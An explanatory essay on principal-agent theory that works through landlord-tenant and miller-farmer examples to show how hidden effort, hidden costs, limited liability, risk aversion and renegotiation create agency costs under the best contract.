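# Principal-agent theory and the agency costs that remain under the best possible contract

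## What an agency cost is

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that deals with delegation. One party, the principal, offers a contract to another, the agent, to carry out a task. The two want different things, and the agent usually knows or does something that the principal cannot observe. An agency cost is what the principal loses as a result, even under the best available contract, compared with a world in which the principal could observe and enforce everything relevant. It excludes losses from careless drafting or bad management.

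The reference textbook is *The Theory of Incentives* (2002), by the Toulouse economists Laffont and Martimort. Its free online draft, *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), discusses one of the oldest cases of delegation, a landlord and a tenant.

### A landlord and a tenant

A landlord hires a tenant to farm her field. A good harvest is worth 100 and a poor one 40. If the tenant takes care over the work, the chance of a good harvest is 80%; if he doesn't, it is 40%. Care costs him 10 in time and trouble, and he has no better offer elsewhere. (The numbers are invented; the model is the draft's.)

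Care is worthwhile because it raises the expected harvest from 64 to 88, a gain of 24, at a cost of 10. A landlord who could watch the field all season, and prove in court what she saw, would offer the tenant 10 for careful work and nothing otherwise. The tenant would accept, and the landlord would keep 78 on average. This is the first best, the outcome when the principal can see and enforce everything relevant.

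Now suppose she sees only the harvest. Her contract can specify one payment after a good harvest, g, and another after a poor one, p, and two conditions limit her choice. The participation constraint requires that the tenant do at least as well by accepting as by refusing:

0.8g + 0.2p − 10 ≥ 0

The incentive constraint requires that he do at least as well by taking care as by not bothering:

0.8g + 0.2p − 10 ≥ 0.4g + 0.6p, which simplifies to g − p ≥ 25

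A flat wage of 10 satisfies the participation constraint but not the incentive constraint, because the tenant would take the money and skip the care. Suppose also that he has no savings, so his pay cannot fall below zero after either harvest, a restriction economists call limited liability. The cheapest contract that induces him to take care then pays 25 after a good harvest and nothing after a poor one. It costs the landlord 20 on average and leaves her with 68. This is the second best, the best outcome a contract can achieve when she cannot see whether he takes care. Her agency cost is 78 − 68 = 10.

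Nothing is wasted, because the tenant works just as carefully as in the first best and the expected harvest is the same. But he receives 20 for work that costs him 10. The extra 10 is a rent, which in this literature means whatever the agent receives above the minimum he would accept, not a payment for land.

If care instead costs the tenant 14, it is still worth having, and the landlord would keep 74 in the first best. But the bonus needed to induce care rises to 35, or 28 on average, which would leave her with 60. She does better to pay no bonus, accept careless farming and keep 64. Her agency cost is again 10, but this time no one gains what she loses.

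| | Care costs 10 | Care costs 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord keeps, first best | 78 | 74 |
| Landlord keeps, second best | 68 | 64 |
| Agency cost | 10 | 10 |
| Part that is rent to the tenant | 10 | 0 |
| Part that is destroyed surplus | 0 | 10 |

When the agent gets no rent in the first best, the agency cost is the rent plus the lost surplus. Laffont and Martimort similarly write the principal's objective as the expected total surplus minus the agent's expected rent. Someone who cared equally about both parties would consider only the surplus, but the principal will give up some surplus to avoid paying rent. Most models produce a mixture of rent and lost surplus, whereas the example produces only one or the other. A risk premium, the extra expected pay that a risk-averse agent needs to accept uncertain pay, counts as lost surplus because the principal pays more and the agent is no better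 off.

### Why conflict or private information alone costs nothing

If a landlord can observe how much care her tenant takes, their conflicting interests alone create no agency cost. The tenant would still rather not take care, but she can make his pay depend on it directly. She is then as well off as if she had farmed the field herself with the same cost of effort as his.

Private information alone doesn't create an agency cost either. A tenant who shared the landlord's goal of the largest harvest net of the trouble it takes would be careful with nobody watching, because 24 is more than 10. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams assumes that members know different things but share one objective, so the remaining problem is to get information to the people who need it.

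Even the two together are sometimes not enough to create an agency cost. If the harvest depended only on the tenant's care, the landlord could infer his care from the harvest. And if the tenant had savings of 10, the landlord could pay him 15 after a good harvest and fine him 10 after a poor one. The gap would still be 25 and his average pay would be exactly 10, so there would be no agency cost, provided he didn't mind the risk. The agency cost in the example therefore requires hidden effort, chance and a tenant without savings.

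Many of these ideas are old. In 1776, as Laffont and Martimort recount, Adam Smith discussed sharecroppers who farmed with the owner's seed, cattle and tools and kept half the crop. Smith thought they had reason to want a large crop but none to put their own savings into the land, since the owner would take half the return. French owners complained that such tenants used the cattle to cart goods, keeping all the profit, instead of to cultivate the land. In 1938 Chester Barnard, who had run the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, attempted a general theory of incentives in management. He considered money a weak motive unless other inducements supported it. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard from insurance into the study of management in 1963. He later observed that principals choose agents for their specialised knowledge, and so "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

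### Three information problems

Laffont and Martimort distinguish three ways in which information can get in the way of a contract.

With hidden knowledge, the agent knows something relevant before signing that the principal does not. An advocate may know how difficult a case is when the client does not, and a tenant may know how cheaply he can farm. This is usually called adverse selection, although "hidden knowledge" describes it better. An agent with low costs can pretend to have high costs, and to prevent this the principal generally has to leave him a rent, meaning a payoff above the minimum he would accept.

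With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after they sign the contract. Examples include the tenant's care and a manager's decision to spend company money on comforts instead of engineers.

The remaining problem is non-verifiability, which arises when both parties know a fact that no court can establish. A landlord and tenant may both know by midsummer that a field is unusually expensive to farm, but be unable to prove it to a judge. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1975 that this could obstruct a deal even between equally informed parties, because one of them can misstate the facts and an outsider would find it costly to discover the truth.

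Yet in the draft's analysis, non-verifiability alone creates no agency cost. Suppose the parties sign nothing until both know the facts. They then bargain with full information and settle on the efficient quantity. If the principal can still dictate terms at that point, she gets the whole surplus. If the two now have equal bargaining power, she gets half, and the other half goes to the agent. She can avoid that loss by proposing a contract at the outset under which both parties later report the facts to the court. The contract attaches a quantity and a payment to every pair of reports, chosen so that each party does best by telling the truth if the other does. The court only has to enforce the terms attached to the reports, including unpleasant terms for reports that disagree, without finding out what really happened. The result therefore needs a court that would really impose those terms,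 and parties who cannot agree afterwards to set them aside. I would emphasize this condition most, as the draft does.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

The term "agency costs" became common largely through work on corporations. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define these costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and a residual loss.

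Their main case is an owner-manager who sells part of the firm to outside shareholders. A manager who owns the whole firm bears the full cost of every dollar spent on perquisites. One who has kept 60% of the shares bears only 60 cents of each dollar, and so will spend more. The shareholders can respond with monitoring, such as audits, budget limits and control systems. The manager can respond with bonding, such as guaranteeing an independent audit or accepting contractual limits on the power to make decisions, though these limits also rule out some profitable moves. Residual loss is the money value of the remaining divergence between the agent's decisions and the ones that would be best for the principal.

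Laffont and Martimort use a narrower measure. In their hidden-action model the agency cost is the second-best cost of getting the agent to make the effort minus the first-best cost of doing so. With care at 10, that is 20 − 10 = 10, exactly what the landlord loses. The match holds only as long as the principal wants the effort in both cases. With care at 14 the gap is 28 − 14 = 14, but the landlord loses only 10, because she can give up on care. If B is the expected gain from effort, and effort is worth its first-best cost, her loss is

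min(second-best cost, B) − first-best cost

The items in the two ways of accounting do not correspond one to one. The draft's basic models contain no spending on monitoring, because the principal takes the available information as given and chooses only the payments. The tenant's rent is not a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, since he does exactly what the landlord wants. If it belongs anywhere in their scheme, it belongs under monitoring, which they define broadly enough to include compensation policies.

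They also differ on who bears the cost. Jensen and Meckling assume that investors foresee the perquisites and pay less for the shares, so the original owner, who is the agent, bears the whole cost no matter who pays the auditor. In the landlord's case, the principal bears it. An estimate of a company's "agency costs" may therefore measure something other than the principal's loss.

### What the models assume

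The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a rent cannot come from the agent's bargaining skill. She may offer any contract that depends on things a court can observe, so the agency cost is a lower limit on what she would lose in practice. Suppose custom allowed the landlord to offer the tenant whose care costs 10 only a share of the crop. He would need about 42% of it to make care worthwhile, or 37 out of an expected 88. She would do better to give him no incentive and keep 64, for a loss of 14 instead of the agency cost of 10.

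The theory assumes that both sides commit to the contract. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a good contract often holds the principal to terms she will later want to change. Suppose the tenant dislikes risk. After he has done the careful work but before the harvest, both would gain if she insured him against a poor crop. But if he expects full insurance from the start, he has no reason to be careful.

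A court enforces the agreement, though its role is easy to overlook because nobody pays a penalty as long as both parties follow the contract. Laffont and Martimort acknowledge a weakness in this assumption. They rely on reputation to keep judges honest, but the same argument could show that a principal and an agent who deal with each other repeatedly can reach an efficient outcome without such a contract.

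Finally, both parties are rational, pursue their own interests and agree on the probabilities. The principal may not know which kind of agent she faces, but she knows how likely each kind is. The draft treats this as a simplification, and its introduction says that cultural norms also strongly influence behavior, particularly in small groups.

### In what sense the cost is unavoidable

In the example of the tenant whose care costs 14, 10 of surplus is wasted. A government planner who also cannot see the tenant's care could raise total surplus from 64 to 74 by ordering the landlord to pay the bonus of 35. The tenant would gain 14 and the landlord would lose 4. The tenant could not compensate her out of his gain, because he has money only after a good harvest, and any payment he made then would cut his bonus below the 35 that makes care worthwhile for him. He would stop taking care, and the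 added surplus would be lost.

Economists call such an outcome constrained efficient because nobody with the same information could make one party better off without making another worse off. Laffont and Martimort conclude that the inefficiency does not justify public intervention on efficiency grounds, since a benevolent policy-maker would face the same constraints as the principal. Their conclusion is limited to efficiency in this sense. A planner who simply added up the two parties' gains would issue the order, but they would class that as redistribution.

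Jensen and Meckling make a similar argument about the firm. They argue that calling agency costs wasteful because they are above zero is like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce. A claim of waste has to rest on a comparison with an arrangement that someone could actually put in place.

Better information can be such an arrangement. If a device costing 6 a season let the landlord prove carelessness in court, she would buy it whether care cost 10 or 14, and her loss would fall from 10 to 6. The effect on total surplus depends on whether the 10 was lost surplus or a transfer. When care costs 14, the device secures care that she would otherwise forgo, and surplus rises from 64 to 68. When care costs 10, surplus falls from 78 to 72, because she spends 6 of real resources to avoid paying a rent that was only a transfer.

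Different institutions can also lower agency costs, although it is harder to say why. Arrow suggested in 1975 that a firm might buy its supplier to learn more about the supplier's business. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart preferred to derive what each party knows from who owns what, rather than assume that a merger improves information. Jensen and Meckling argue that anyone who found a feasible arrangement with lower agency costs than the corporation would have to explain why it had not already replaced the corporation.

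## When the agent knows its costs and the principal does not

The landlord's trouble with her tenant began only after he had signed. With hidden knowledge, the trouble is there before anyone signs.

A miller, the principal, wants grain from a farmer, the agent. She can weigh what he delivers, and a court will enforce any payment she attaches to any quantity. Only the farmer knows what a tonne costs him to grow. It is either 2 or 4, and the miller thinks the two equally likely. The more grain she has, the less another tonne is worth to her. She values q tonnes at

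S(q) = 10q − q²/2

which makes one more tonne worth S′(q) = 10 − q. The farmer has no better offer elsewhere. (The numbers are again invented; the model is the basic one in Laffont and Martimort's draft.)

### Why the full-information contracts fail

A miller who knew the farmer's cost would buy until the last tonne was worth what it cost to grow. She would buy 8 tonnes from a low-cost farmer and 6 from a high-cost one, paying 16 for the 8 tonnes and 24 for the 6, which just covers the farmer's costs. The trade would create a surplus of 32 with a low-cost farmer and 18 with a high-cost one, or 25 on average, and she would keep all of it.

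Suppose she doesn't know the farmer's cost and makes both offers. A high-cost farmer takes the 6-tonne offer, as she hopes, because growing 8 tonnes for 16 would lose him 16. But a low-cost farmer takes it too, because it pays 24 and 6 tonnes cost him only 12, leaving him a profit of 12. She therefore gets 6 tonnes and keeps 18 from either kind of farmer.

To find something better, write L and H for the low and high unit costs and D for the gap between them, here 2. The principal's menu has two lines. One offers tL for qL tonnes and suits the low-cost agent; the other offers tH for qH tonnes and suits the high-cost agent. After costs, each earns from his own line

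uL = tL − L·qL and uH = tH − H·qH

Participation requires that neither amount be negative. The incentive constraints require that neither agent prefer the other's line. A low-cost agent who takes the high-cost line earns uH plus a saving of D on each tonne. A high-cost agent who takes the low-cost line earns uL minus an extra cost of D on each tonne. So the menu works only if

uL ≥ uH + D·qH

uH ≥ uL − D·qL

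Of these four conditions, only two hold the principal back. If the high-cost agent at least breaks even and the low-cost agent prefers his own line, then the low-cost agent earns at least D·qH, and his participation takes care of itself. The high-cost agent's temptation to pass for a low-cost one is also harmless as long as qL is at least as large as qH, which turns out to be true here. The principal can therefore lower the payments until

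uH = 0 and uL = D·qH

### The rent and the output cut

The low-cost agent's surplus, D·qH, is called an information rent. It depends on the high-cost agent's output because the low-cost agent would deliver that amount if he claimed to have high costs. The low-cost agent's own output does not affect the rent.

With v as the chance that the agent has low costs, the principal's expected payoff is

v[S(qL) − L·qL] + (1 − v)[S(qH) − H·qH] − v·D·qH

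The first two terms are the expected surplus and the last is the expected rent. Since qL affects only the surplus, she leaves it at its first-best level of 8. An extra tonne from the high-cost agent adds (1 − v)(S′(qH) − H) to expected surplus but also adds v·D to the expected rent. The two effects balance when

S′(qH) = H + [v/(1 − v)]·D

In the example the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, so she cuts qH from 6 tonnes to 4. The first small cut below 6 loses almost no surplus, because the last tonne was worth hardly more than it cost to grow, but it saves rent of 2 per tonne whenever the farmer has low costs. She stops at 4, where a further small cut would lose as much surplus as it saved in rent.

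The best menu is then 8 tonnes for 24 or 4 tonnes for 16. A low-cost farmer earns 8 from either option, so a tiny extra payment for the larger order would make him strictly prefer it. A high-cost farmer would lose 8 by taking the larger order.

| | Tonnes from low-cost agent | Tonnes from high-cost agent | Low-cost agent's rent | Principal keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 8 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
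| Best menu | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| First-best outputs kept | 8 | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| One contract for both | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| High-cost agent refused | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The agency cost is 25 − 20 = 5. Of this, 4 is rent, because the miller pays a rent of 8 half of the time. The other 1 is lost surplus, because trade with a high-cost farmer, which also happens half of the time, yields 16 instead of 18.

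The rule can be read as the principal treating a tonne from the high-cost agent as if it cost 6, with 4 for growing it and 2 for not knowing the agent's type. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this logic to a regulated firm whose price and subsidy depend on the costs it reports. The same algebra covers a seller who doesn't know how much each buyer cares about quality. She sells the efficient quality to the buyers who care most and a lower quality than is efficient to the rest, so that the first group won't switch to the cheaper version. Similarly, a lender who can't tell productive borrowers from unproductive ones lends the unproductive ones less than the efficient amount.

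### When the principal refuses the high-cost agent

Serving the high-cost agent brings in surplus when he turns up and costs the principal rent when he doesn't. She does better to refuse him when

v·D·qH ≥ (1 − v)[S(qH) − H·qH]

where qH is the output that the rule prescribes. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so she serves him and ends up with 20 instead of 16. As low costs become more likely, the balance shifts.

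| Chance of low costs | Tonnes from high-cost agent | Expected rent | Destroyed surplus | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the chance of low costs reaches 75%, the miller counts a high-cost farmer's grain as costing 10 a tonne, which is all the first tonne is worth to her, so she stops buying from him. The agency cost peaks at about 5.4, when that chance is about 62%. It is nearly all rent when low costs are rare. Once she refuses high-cost farmers, it is all destroyed surplus, and low-cost farmers lose their rent too. A low-cost farmer therefore does best in a district where most farmers have high costs.

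If the first small quantity were valuable enough (formally, if S′(0) were infinite), the miller would always buy at least a little from everyone. A fixed cost can make her refuse high-cost farmers even then. Suppose any farmer must spend 10 on equipment before growing anything, and low and high costs are again equally likely. Trade with a high-cost farmer would still create a surplus of 8, and with full information the miller would keep 15 on average. Without full information, she keeps 10 on average if she serves both kinds and 11 if she refuses the high-cost farmer. She therefore refuses, and the whole agency cost of 4 is surplus that nobody gets.

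All this assumes that she knows the probability v, but Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the regulator's version of the problem without any such probabilities. They look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's costs are.

### A continuum of costs

Most of the research literature lets the cost θ take any value in a range. Let F(θ) be the share of agents with costs below θ, and f(θ) the density of agents at θ. Asking for less output from agents near θ loses surplus on those agents only, in proportion to f(θ), but it reduces the rent of every agent with lower costs, in proportion to F(θ). The rule becomes

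S′(q(θ)) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The rent of an agent with cost θ is the sum of the outputs q that the principal asks of every type with a higher cost, which is the integral of q from θ to the highest cost.

If the farmer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4, then F(θ)/f(θ) = θ − 2 and the miller orders q = 12 − 2θ tonnes, compared with 10 − θ in the first best. Only a farmer with a cost of 2 produces the efficient amount. A farmer with a cost of 3 delivers 6 tonnes instead of 7 and earns a rent of 5. The miller's agency cost averages 6, of which about 5.3 is rent.

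The rule works directly as long as F(θ)/f(θ) doesn't fall as costs rise, which is true of most standard distributions. If the ratio falls steeply enough, the formula would require more from some high-cost agents than from agents with slightly lower costs. No menu of contracts can achieve this, so the principal has to offer a group of neighbouring types the same contract.

### Why no cleverer contract does better

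So far the miller has chosen among menus with one line for each possible cost. The revelation principle implies that she cannot do better with a longer menu, a questionnaire or several rounds of haggling.

Any arrangement the miller could commit to gives the farmer a set of things he can say or do, and attaches a quantity and a payment to each. A low-cost farmer and a high-cost farmer would each choose what suits him best and end up with certain terms. If the miller instead offered a menu of just those two sets of terms, each type of farmer would take his own, because he could have had the other's terms under the original arrangement by doing what the other did, and he chose not to. The menu therefore reproduces the outcome of the original arrangement and satisfies both incentive constraints. Since no such menu leaves the miller more than 20, no arrangement does.

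Choosing the order by lottery wouldn't help her here. The farmer's expected costs and rent would depend only on the average number of tonnes, and she would rather have that average for certain because each extra tonne is worth less to her than the last. Laffont and Martimort show that lotteries can help with other cost functions, but a court would struggle to tell whether the principal had drawn the lot honestly.

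Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the principle in 1973. Several others extended it, including Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 economics prize partly for this work. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explained, researchers use the principle to solve a problem in its simplest form and then translate the answer into a realistic institution. They do not expect real suppliers to report their costs truthfully on a form. For the miller whose farmer may have any cost from 2 to 4, the realistic institution is a price list. She posts a payment of 6q − q²/4 − 4 for any delivery between 4 and 8 tonnes, and a farmer who maximizes his own profit delivers exactly 12 − 2θ without telling her anything.

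### Signing before the agent knows his cost

The miller can avoid the agency cost entirely if she signs the contract early enough. Suppose they meet in winter, when the farmer knows no more than she does about whether a tonne will cost him 2 or 4, and he doesn't mind risk. She could in effect sell him the business by charging a fee of 25 and promising to pay him S(q) for whatever he delivers. He would then weigh the full value of each tonne against its cost, and deliver 8 tonnes if the cost is low or 6 if it is high. He gains 7 in the first case and loses 7 in the second, so on average he breaks even and is willing to sign. She keeps 25 in either case, so the contract would suit her even if she were risk-averse.

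A gentler version of the contract pays 22 for 8 tonnes and 18 for 6. The farmer then gains 6 if his costs are low and loses 6 if they are high, and the miller still gets 25 on average. This gap of 12 is the smallest that will stop a low-cost farmer from pretending to have high costs, but the farmer now pays for it himself when his costs are high.

This works only if he bears that loss. If he can walk away in spring, once he knows that his costs are high, he will, because growing 6 tonnes would cost him 24 and bring in 18. To keep him, the miller must let each kind of farmer at least break even, and she is back to 20. Laffont and Martimort give this as one reason to treat the agent as already informed when he signs.

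A wealth limit has a similar effect, even if he cannot leave. Let w be the most he can lose.

| Most the farmer can lose | Tonnes from high-cost agent | Farmer's expected rent | Miller keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 0 | 25 |

Up to w = 4, each extra unit that the farmer can lose reduces his expected rent by one unit and leaves output unchanged. Beyond that, his wealth allows the principal to undo the output cut. He never pays her anything under the gentler contract, but the limit binds because he has to spend 24 on growing grain that earns him 18. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* studies this kind of limit, a cap on the penalty that a risk-neutral agent can suffer after the event.

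Part of the cost also returns if the farmer is risk-averse. The miller must then pay him a premium for facing two such different results, and she can shrink the difference by ordering less when his costs are high. That order is between 4 and 6 tonnes, and it approaches 4 as his dislike of losses grows.

Even when the farmer is risk-neutral and wealthy, some surplus is lost if the principal wants more from the high-cost agent than from the low-cost one. Suppose high-cost grain is better in a way that the miller can taste but cannot prove in court, and q tonnes of it are worth 16q − q²/2 to her. She would like 12 tonnes of it, against 8 of the ordinary kind. But any extra payment that persuades a high-cost farmer to grow 4 more tonnes would also persuade a low-cost farmer, so her best option is to order 10 tonnes from either. Expected surplus is then 50 instead of 52, however early they sign.

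### After the agent has revealed his cost

The farmer who knows his cost when he signs chooses the line offering 16 for 4 tonnes, so the miller learns that his costs are high. A fifth tonne would be worth more than 5 to her and would cost him 4 to produce. If they replace the contract with one for 6 tonnes at a total of 24, she gains 2 and he loses nothing. With a slightly higher payment, both would gain.

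But a low-cost farmer who expects this will also take the 4-tonne line and wait for the better offer. He would make 12 that way, instead of the 8 he gets for being honest. To keep him honest, the miller would have to let him make 12 from the start, which would lower her average to 19. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, point out that courts do not usually stop two parties from replacing an old contract by mutual consent. They add that if contracts can cover every contingency, this freedom can only reduce what the parties expect to gain when they sign, because any change that helped could have gone into the original contract.

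In a single season, the parties can prevent renegotiation by having the farmer deliver 4 tonnes or 8 without first announcing his cost. By the time the miller learns the cost, the season is over. It also helps if output depends on equipment that would be expensive to enlarge later. Distortions can remain in the final contract even when the parties can renegotiate for an unlimited number of rounds before carrying it out, as *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships* (Poitevin and Beaudry, 1993) shows in a signalling model.

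Renegotiation is harder to avoid when the relationship continues. Suppose the farmer's cost is the same for two seasons, and the second season counts δ times as much as the first (δ can exceed 1 if the second season is longer). A miller who could commit not to renegotiate would repeat the one-season menu, so she would order too little from a high-cost farmer in the second season even though she would already know his cost. If she cannot rule out renegotiation, she can have the farmer reveal his cost in the first season and accept that her second-season orders will be efficient, or she can offer everyone the same contract in the first season and learn nothing until the second.

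| | First-season tonnes, low / high cost | Second-season tonnes, low / high cost | Miller keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 20 + 20δ |
| Cost revealed at once | 8 / 4 | 8 / 6 | 20 + 19δ |
| Cost hidden in first season | 6 / 6 | 8 / 4 | 18 + 20δ |

Early revelation is the better of these two until the second season counts twice as much as the first. At that point each leaves her 58, compared with 60 under commitment. A mixture, in which a low-cost farmer hides his cost with a probability of about 62%, leaves her slightly more, about 58.2. She remains unsure whether a farmer who took the high-cost line really has high costs, so it is worth her while to keep part of the cut in output.

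Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that renegotiation tends to slow the release of information. Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, had found the same conflict in labour contracts, where a firm's employment level reveals how profitable it is. Rigidity can then be valuable. If the first season's planting also fixed the second season's crop, the miller would recover her 20 + 20δ. The parties may even prefer not to install a monitoring system, since a principal who learns less early on has less reason to rewrite the contract.

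The problem is worse when the principal can only sign contracts for one season at a time. A farmer who reveals low costs this year can expect an offer of 16 for 8 tonnes next year, which leaves him no rent. Suppose the seasons count equally and the miller still wants 4 tonnes from a high-cost farmer this year. A low-cost farmer could then gain 8 this year and 12 next year by pretending to have high costs. To get him to be honest, the miller would have to pay him both amounts on top of his costs of 16, or 36 for 8 tonnes. But at that price a high-cost farmer would also take the order, make a profit of 4, and quit before next year's offer. This is called the ratchet effect because good performance today raises what the principal demands tomorrow. In the model of Laffont and Tirole (1988), where the agent's ability can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period scheme separates all the types,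 and many of them behave alike.

A principal can regain some credibility when she has several agents who can all see whether she keeps her word. In *Turning the Ratchet*, a 2024 paper, the agents stop revealing anything once she breaks her word. If everyone is patient enough, the agents either never reveal their types or all reveal them, one after another. Each gets strong incentives when he first discloses his type, and the reward for that disclosure later fades away.

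The revelation principle also needs revising, because its proof assumes that the principal will keep to the terms attached to each report. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) provide a version for a principal who can commit to only one period at a time. The agent can still report truthfully, but he reports privately, in effect to an intermediary who announces the current terms and tells the principal only the updated odds on the agent's type. The principal then chooses how much to learn as well as what to buy, and her later plans must be ones she will still want to carry out with that information.

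## When the principal cannot see the agent's effort

The landlord and her tenant have the same information when they sign the contract, but afterwards she can't see whether he takes care of the field. The harvest is worth either 100 or 40. Care costs him 10 and raises the chance of the larger harvest from 40% to 80%, which adds 24 to the expected value of the harvest. Whether she can get him to take this care for 10 depends on his savings and his attitude to risk.

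### Selling the harvest to the tenant

Suppose he has plenty of savings and cares only about his average income. The landlord can then sell him the harvest in advance for 78. He owes her the 78 whatever happens and keeps everything the field produces, so he works carefully because doing so adds 24 to his own income. He collects 88 on average, which just covers the price and his trouble. She gets 78 without watching him, the same amount she would get if she had watched him all season.

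The drawback is that after a poor harvest he has paid 78 for a crop worth 40. He bears much less risk under the earlier contract that pays him 15 after a good harvest and fines him 10 after a poor one. Write p for the chance of success with effort, p₀ for the chance without it, d for the difference between them and k for the cost of effort. The payments in this milder contract are

after a success: (1 − p₀)k/d

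after a failure: −p₀k/d

The gap between the two payments is k/d, here 25, the smallest that makes effort worthwhile. Selling the harvest to the tenant creates a gap of 60. If care turns out to cost 11 instead of 10, the tenant who bought the harvest will still be careful, but the one on the contract with the gap of 25 won't.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two other situations in which hidden effort costs the principal nothing, even if the agent dislikes risk. In one, chance does not affect the result. In the other, certain bad results cannot occur if the agent has done the work. For example, if a tended field never yields less than 40 but a neglected one sometimes does, the landlord can pay a flat wage and threaten a heavy fine for any harvest below 40, which a careful tenant will never have to pay.

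Usually, though, bad luck can make a careful tenant look careless. Careful tenants then get fined too, which is a problem if they can't pay or mind the risk.

### An agent who cannot pay a fine

A tenant without savings cannot pay the fine of 10, so the landlord must go back to offering the bonus of 25, which costs her 20 on average and leaves him an economic rent of 10.

The rent is exactly what he could collect by accepting the contract and neglecting the field, since he would still have a 40% chance of earning 25. A careful tenant must do at least as well as that, or he wouldn't be careful. In general,

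expected pay = pk/d

rent = p₀k/d

Savings reduce the rent one for one. A tenant who can pay a fine of 4 gets a rent of 6, and one who can pay 10 gets none.

The landlord will therefore pay for care only if it adds at least 20 to the expected harvest, although it costs the tenant only 10. She pays for it when it adds 24, but if it added 15, she would let him neglect the field because care would cost her 20. They would then lose the surplus of 5 that care would have produced.

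The loss can be a large part of what the two could have made together. Suppose a success is worth 100. It is certain if the agent makes an effort costing 98 and has a 1% chance otherwise. Effort would leave a surplus of 2, but the bonus needed to induce it is about 99, so the principal keeps about 1, roughly what she would get by asking for no effort. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) constructs worse cases. With ten possible levels of effort, the best contract without fines may earn the principal barely more than a tenth of the first-best surplus. If the agent doesn't mind risk and can always do nothing at no cost, the loss can't get much worse than that. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) report in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that when such an agent has n possible actions, the best contract that gives the agent a fixed share of output always earns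 the principal at least 1/n of the first-best surplus.

### An agent who dislikes risk

Now give the tenant his savings back, but suppose that he dislikes risk. Each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the last, and the money needed to give him a utility of u is

h(u) = u + ru²/2

where r measures his dislike of risk. Laffont and Martimort use this form as an approximation for modest stakes. With r = 0.05, and care costing him 10 units of utility, a landlord who could see his work would pay him a flat 12.5.

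When she can't see it, he must do better by taking care than by neglecting the field, and she has no reason to leave him more than he needs to accept. These two conditions fix his utility from pay at 15 after a good harvest and −10 after a poor one. In money, he receives about 20.6 or pays a fine of 7.5. Her expected cost is

0.8 × 20.6 − 0.2 × 7.5 = 15

which is 2.5 more than if she could see his care.

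To get the general formula, take any uncertain pay that gives the agent an average utility of m. With this h, its expected cost is h(m) plus r/2 times the variance of his utility. The average has to equal k, so that he accepts, and the gap between success and failure has to be k/d. A gap of that size has a variance of p(1 − p)(k/d)², so the cost of hiding effort from the principal is

agency cost = r·k²·p(1 − p) / (2d²)

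The effort cost k is squared because doubling the stakes of a gamble quadruples its variance. If care cost 5 instead of 10, the premium would fall from 2.5 to about 0.6. When d is small, success depends little on effort, so only a large gap in pay makes effort worthwhile. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a hard-working agent still depends on luck. For a given d, it is largest when he succeeds half the time and zero when he always succeeds, since he then never pays the fine.

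Risk aversion alone creates a cost but no rent, because the extra 2.5 only compensates the tenant for bearing risk. Limited liability gives him a rent equal to what the principal loses, as long as she still pays him enough to induce effort.

Whether the tenant is poor or risk-averse matters when the landlord decides that care is too expensive. If care adds 15 and the tenant is poor but indifferent to risk, giving it up wastes 5 of surplus. If care adds 14 and he is risk-averse but able to pay a fine, getting him to take care would cost her 15 even if he ended up no better off. In that second case, an outsider who also couldn't see his care could not have made the pair better off by ordering her to pay for it.

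Both costs rise with the chance that a neglected field does well anyway:

| Chance of a good harvest without care | Gap needed between good and poor | Rent, if he is risk-neutral and can't pay a fine | Risk premium, if he is risk-averse and can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 16.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 4.4 |

For the risk-averse tenant, the gap is in units of utility. In the top row, a tenant who neglects the field can never earn the bonus, so the rent disappears. The risk premium remains because careful work still fails one time in five.

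### Poor and risk-averse at once

Many agents are both risk-averse and short of wealth. A tenant with risk aversion r = 0.05 and no savings would have to receive about 40.6 after a good harvest and nothing after a poor one.

| Expected cost of securing care | Tenant indifferent to risk | Tenant with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord sees his care | 10 | 12.5 |
| She can't, but he can pay a fine | 10 | 15 |
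| She can't, and he can't pay a fine | 20 | 32.5 |

Care adds 24, so the landlord would still pay for it if she faced only one of the obstacles. With both, it would cost her 32.5, so she does without it. Of that 32.5, 12.5 compensates the agent for his effort, 17.5 is rent and 2.5 is the risk premium. The rent is so large because the bonus has to be big enough to motivate him, and each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the last.

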